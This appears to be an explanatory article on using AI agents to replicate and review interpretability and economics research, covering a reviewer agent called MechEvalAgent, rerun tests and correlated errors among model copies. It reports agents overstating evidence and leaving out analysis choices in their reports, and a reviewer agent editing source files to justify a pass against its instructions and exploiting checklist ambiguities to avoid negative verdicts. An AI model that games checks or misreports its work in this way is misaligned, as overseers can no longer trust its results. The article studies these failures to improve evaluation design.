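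In one project, an agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit. Its report described the evidence as "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit had retained −4.2% of the original performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its memory of the published result. Another project's report gave a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full network's, but repeating the experiment gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The reported figure was too low, but the same kind of undisclosed choice could just as easily have inflated it.

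Human experts using the same checklist found 87 problems across the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checklist items, compared with about 45% for versions that could read the report or the code but not run anything. However, the experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one human reviewer. MechEvalAgent also reviewed each project three times and counted any problem that appeared in at least one review, which would tend to increase its total.

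In early runs, the reviewer sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers then restricted its file access and tracked every change. The reviewer also exploited ambiguities in the checklist to avoid negative verdicts. An evaluator should therefore give a reviewing agent a read-only copy of the project and a numerical rule for each decision.

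Repeating an experiment on the same data can't detect adaptive overfitting, because an overfitted circuit gets the same inflated score each time. The trial on new data could detect it, but MechEvalAgent needs only one successful example to pass a finding, and it may try up to three alternative models or datasets. One success shows that a finding can hold elsewhere, but not that its average score is accurate. For a circuit claim, the reviewer should run the frozen circuit on a fixed number of new pairs and report the mean.

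### Errors that every copy repeats

Agreement between reruns shows that a result doesn't depend on one lucky session, but every session may share the same mistaken assumption. If five reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of missing an error, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five could miss it as much as 20% of the time.

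Selective replay doesn't detect such mistakes because it measures only how an agent's choice responds to the data. An agent that always used a flawed recovery formula would have a multiplier of 1, which would leave its p-value unchanged. A reproducer might use the same formula and get the same misleading gain. In the review by Bai and colleagues, the model that repeats an experiment could misread an ambiguous plan the same way as the model that wrote the plan.

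Copies of a model also share training data. The original minimum-wage study came up in 18.7% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's logs, so Gunsilius and colleagues reran the analysis with the variable names, dates and places disguised. The multiplier barely changed, rising to 1.01, which suggests that the model didn't avoid selection because it recognised the study. Bertran and colleagues raise a related problem for the fresh-reproducer test. If the model was trained on the validation examples, the reproducer already has information it was supposed to get only from the message. They suggest using data collected after the model's training ended.

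A reviewer from another developer can help. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol check whether GPT-6-Luna's analyses were sound, then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit GPT-6.1-Sol's verdicts. But models from different developers learn from many of the same papers and may repeat the same errors. An evaluator could measure how often this happens on the small transformers that Khan and colleagues compiled, where the role of each component is known. If two models often assign the same wrong role to a component, their agreement on an unfamiliar circuit is weak evidence that they are right.
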